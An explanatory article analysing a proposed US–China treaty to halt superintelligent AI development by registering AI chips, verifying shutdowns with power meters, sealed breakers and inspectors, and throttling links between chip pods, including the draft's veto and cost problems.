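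Inspectors would then only have to check whether the chips are running, which is much easier than establishing what they are computing. However, the draft may let either the United States or China prevent the shutdown.

### What the draft restricts

The draft aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. It works mainly by controlling hardware, because software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). The limits on training count arithmetic operations:

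- Above 10^24 operations, the draft prohibits training a new model. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already taken about three times as many.
- Above 10^23, it prohibits further training of an existing model. This limit is aimed at powerful models from before the treaty.
- Above 10^22, permitted training needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

Any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s must be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need two years to perform 10^24 operations. States have 120 days to find and consolidate these chips and to register their serial numbers and connections. They must then update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

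Inspectors would know from the register exactly what has to be off. The draft also calls on states to avoid keeping AI chips in the same facilities as other computers, so that an operator could shut down an AI hall without cutting off a bank's servers.

### Checking that chips are off

An H100 draws 700 watts, so a site with 100,000 of them draws 70 megawatts. A violator would need about 390 chips, drawing some 270 kilowatts, to complete a forbidden run of 10^24 operations in 30 days. While the site is busy, that is 0.4 percent of its power draw, and the operator can say that the chips are answering customers' queries. If the site is supposed to be off, 270 kilowatts is a violation whatever the chips are doing. Even 16 H100s would draw 11 kilowatts. Newer chips do more work per watt, so inspectors would have to investigate smaller readings as hardware improved.

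The draft leaves the procedure open. One possible sequence is:

1. The operator gives the verifier sealed copies of its logs and shuts down the servers. The logs have to come first, because the chips' working memory is lost with the power.
2. Electricians open the circuit breakers that feed the AI racks, and inspectors lock and seal them.
3. Inspectors attach their own meters to the supply and look for other sources of power.
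4. Cameras watch the breakers, the racks and the exits.

Each of these devices can miss something that another would detect. A meter on the grid connection would miss a generator or batteries, and a sealed breaker would not reveal a second cable. Neither would detect chips being moved to another building, so inspectors also have to count the chips, seal the racks and watch the doors. Scher and Thiergart expect a data center's existing fences and cameras to be enough for watching the doors, if both sides can monitor them.

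Power meters are especially well suited to checking that chips stay off. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes meters that detect tampering and can report remotely that they have worked without interruption. These meters don't show what the chips are computing, which would be a serious weakness in a working data center but hardly matters where the chips are supposed to be off.

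Sealing racks is also quicker than examining chips. A site with 100,000 chips in racks of 72 has about 1,400 racks. At ten minutes a rack, a team of ten would finish in three days, compared with seven and a half days to examine the sample of 300 chips in the worked case. Allowing two days for travel, sealing 200 sites in a month would take 340 inspectors, about half the 670 needed to examine chips. Few would need to be hardware security specialists, because they would not have to recognise an altered chip.

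The last sites would still not be sealed for almost a month. Until then, other states could monitor them remotely. Scher and colleagues note that sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents generally have a distinctive heat signature in satellite images, and that governments can share electricity data more readily than most intelligence. Other states could therefore tell within days whether a large site had shut down, but not whether a few hundred chips were still running.

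A shutdown gives the verifier time, because no training run can progress on chips without power. But it provides no evidence about earlier runs, and a developer that has already trained a forbidden model could use a copy on hidden chips.

### Who can enter, and when

The draft has separate rules for declared sites and suspected ones.

| | Continuous verification at declared sites | Challenge inspections of suspected sites |
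|---|---|---|
| What starts it | The treaty requires it at all times | A request or the technical body's analysis, then a Council decision by consensus |
| Access | Continuous; the site might have to be within 12 hours of an international airport | Within 24 hours of the Council's decision |
| Inspectors | The technical body decides whether to use them | Both the inspected and the requesting party must approve them |
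| Annual limit | None | 20 in each party's territory |

A surge of inspectors would fall under continuous verification. The technical body chooses the methods at declared sites, so it could respond to a broken check by sending more inspectors, and the limit of 20 would not apply. But inspectors are only one of the listed methods, along with cameras, power and heat measurements, chip security features, and reruns of declared work. A site that had relied on cameras and chip features might have no inspectors when those failed. The 12-hour rule is also just an example of what accessibility "may include", and it covers only declared sites.

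Challenge inspections would be a poor way to carry out a surge. If a country had 100 declared sites, inspecting each once at 20 a year would take five years. They are better suited to investigating a suspected secret data center. Scher and colleagues modeled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but their search rule is stricter. While inspectors wait for access, officials may search any person or vehicle leaving the site, whereas the convention exempts private cars and people on foot.

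The voting rule is much weaker than the convention's. An Executive Council decides whether to inspect, and at first its only members are the United States and China. Either could block an inspection on its own territory, whereas the convention gives the accused state no vote. Access must be granted within 24 hours of the Council's decision, but the draft sets no deadline for the decision itself.

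### From a broken check to a shutdown

Article X requires the technical body to pass everything it receives about compliance, unfiltered, to the United States and China. If researchers told the body that operators can copy the attestation keys out of a widely used AI chip, both governments would learn of the flaw while every data center was still running, and either could try to exploit it before the body reached a conclusion.

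The body then has to assess whether its remaining methods give "sufficient assurance", which the draft does not define. If it decides that meters, network checks and extra inspectors are enough, the chips stay on. The draft sets no deadline for this assessment or for any resulting shutdown, although a site with 100,000 H100s could exceed the limit on new training in under three hours.

If the body finds its methods insufficient, the shutdown should follow automatically. However, Article III lets each Council member veto the body's decisions, and the draft does not make clear whether an assessment counts as a decision. If it does, either government could keep its own chips running. The body's director-general can act alone for 30 days in an emergency, but only to change the training limits, the size of the chip groups that states must declare, or the boundaries of restricted research, not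 to order a shutdown.

The draft also mentions features that would let the Council disable chips remotely if it could not verify compliance. The version of Article VII on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists similar methods but omits remote deactivation. A remote switch would be quick, but it could depend on the same chip security that had just failed. An altered chip might keep computing while reporting that it was off, whereas inspectors who have sealed a breaker do not need to rely on the chip's report.

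Restarting the chips could also cause a dispute, because the draft has no test for when the power may come back on. Presumably the technical body would have to approve its methods again, and a Council member might veto that decision. If the flaw affected only Chinese chips, the United States could use its veto to keep them off indefinitely. Beijing would foresee this and have a good reason to veto the shutdown itself.

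A state that refused a valid shutdown order would violate the treaty, but as a Council member it could probably block a formal finding against itself. Its rival could still impose its own sanctions. Article XII also permits "Protective Actions" as a last resort, including cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware. These require credible evidence that a state is trying to develop superintelligence or is about to, and other states have less evidence once a verification method has failed. They would have to decide whether the refusal itself was enough evidence to justify an attack.

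### Slow links as a partial fallback

Under Article VII(4), the technical body can restrict how chips operate without switching them off, by limiting their speed, the precision of their arithmetic, or the links between them. Limits on speed and precision might depend on the chips' own software, which inspectors could not trust after a failure of chip security. The links, however, run through cables and switches that inspectors can examine.

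Scher and Thiergart calculate how slow the links between pods of 128 chips would have to be to hinder training, using Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as an example. Pods that train this model together must each send about 812 gigabytes of updates every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second. A pod answering text queries needs to receive only about 85 kilobytes a second. A violator could reduce the training traffic by compressing the updates and exchanging them less often. If each technique cuts the traffic by a factor of 100, training needs 13.1 megabytes a second. A limit of 125 kilobytes a second would still make training about 100 times slower, but leave enough capacity for text queries.

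At that speed, loading the model into a pod would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart would therefore allow a fast connection through a physical switch, perhaps once every 48 hours. Pods could also use it to exchange training updates, but each would train alone for about 28,000 steps between connections. In two experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite, the separate groups trained for between 125 and 500 steps before exchanging updates.

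Inspectors could confirm that the slow equipment was in place and that no unlisted cable bypassed it, and could check how long the fast switch stayed open. Metal enclosures around the pods could block signals from hidden radio transmitters. But inspectors would not know what was happening inside a pod, which matters for the draft's lower limits. One pod of H100s would take about 90 days to perform 10^24 operations but only nine days to perform 10^23, the limit for further training of an existing model. Slow links with monthly inspections could therefore prevent a developer from training a large new model, but would not prevent further training that made a powerful existing model more capable.

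Smaller pods would help, because a pod of 13 chips would need 90 days to reach 10^23 operations. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that about ten chips could hold some of the best models, but pods of that size answer queries less efficiently than larger ones.

If better training methods cut the data that pods must exchange by another factor of 100, almost all of the slowdown would disappear. The draft tries to prevent this by restricting research into training methods that would work outside monitored facilities. The hardware limit therefore depends partly on a research ban, which is harder to verify.

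The chips could stay off while operators rewired their halls. Inspectors could then release the pods one at a time as they checked each pod's connections. Some services would resume within days or weeks, rather than the years it would take to get replacement chips.

### Starting with inspectors

Scher and colleagues would start by giving inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, then rely more on technology as it matures. They argue that today's chips probably have flaws that would let owners bypass remote monitoring, and that owners could decline to install new monitoring software. They expect secure chip features to need another two to five years of development. Retrofitting existing chips might then take one to two years if the verifier already knew where they were. Until the technology is ready, they think the likely choices are continuous on-site monitoring and switching the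 chips off.

They cite ordinary regulation as precedent. The American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant, and American meat plants may not slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are present. The meat rule resembles the draft's fallback because work stops when nobody can check it, without anyone having to accuse the plant of wrongdoing.

Relying first on human inspectors protects the agreement while the technology is new, because a broken chip feature would matter little if inspectors were still doing most of the verification. But Scher and colleagues expect better chip features to reduce the number of inspections, so the inspectorate might be much smaller if a flaw were discovered ten years into the treaty. The treaty would need to set a minimum number of trained inspectors and require funding for them even after they seemed unnecessary.

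### The price of switching off

Leaving all 20 million chips in the worked case idle would waste about $13 billion a month. This assumes that the chips cost about $625 billion in total, at the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, and have a useful life of four years. The estimate excludes the lost services, which could be worth far more. Scher and Thiergart consider a shutdown suitable for emergencies or transitions, and warn that AI systems may by then support critical services. Article VII(3) makes no exception for such services.

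Even at $50,000 each for the month, the 670 inspectors in the worked case would cost about $34 million, roughly the value lost in two hours of a worldwide shutdown. If their work let the chips restart a day earlier, it would save many times that amount. A surge of inspectors might therefore be more useful during a shutdown than as a way to avoid one, provided that they could establish what the parties needed to know.

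Article VII(5) allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive facilities, so military and intelligence sites would depend most on the technology that might fail. Governments would also be especially reluctant to switch these sites off. But verifying a shutdown would reveal few secrets, since inspectors could seal the power supply outside the building, though they would still need some assurance that there was no generator inside.

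Switching off chips when a check fails also gives almost everyone involved a reason to deny the failure. Chip owners would lose income, and both Council members would lose computing capacity. The same two governments appoint the director-general, can jointly recall that person, and fund the budget. A government could also admit the flaw but argue, sometimes correctly, that the remaining verification layers were sufficient. The drafters could make it harder to claim this falsely by agreeing in advance which combinations of checks are enough to keep chips running.

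Removing the vetoes would make a shutdown more certain but also make abuse easier. Baker and colleagues urge caution with verification tools that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. In a council of two, that requirement gives each government a veto. The drafters could instead let the shutdown begin automatically, require both governments to agree to end it, and set a fixed date for reviewing whether the chips can restart.

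### Official positions

The draft is a proposal by private researchers, who acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) repeat this in a July 2026 version with the same title. Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme, also a private proposal, similarly falls back on switching hardware off.

A brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board is closer to an official source, although it does not represent the UN's position. The Board lists human audits as one way to verify AI, but notes that they require access and trust. It finds hardware checks attractive partly because they do not depend on auditors' capacity to oversee a growing number of AI systems. Expert estimates for developing such checks range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility", yet the brief contains no rule for what the parties should do if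 the checks fail.

Governments have agreed on much less than the draft treaty proposes. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 agreement in which the United States and China restricted AI control over nuclear weapons, but it does not cover data centers. They suggest building on it with a joint promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Tests of ways to verify how chips are used would come two stages later.
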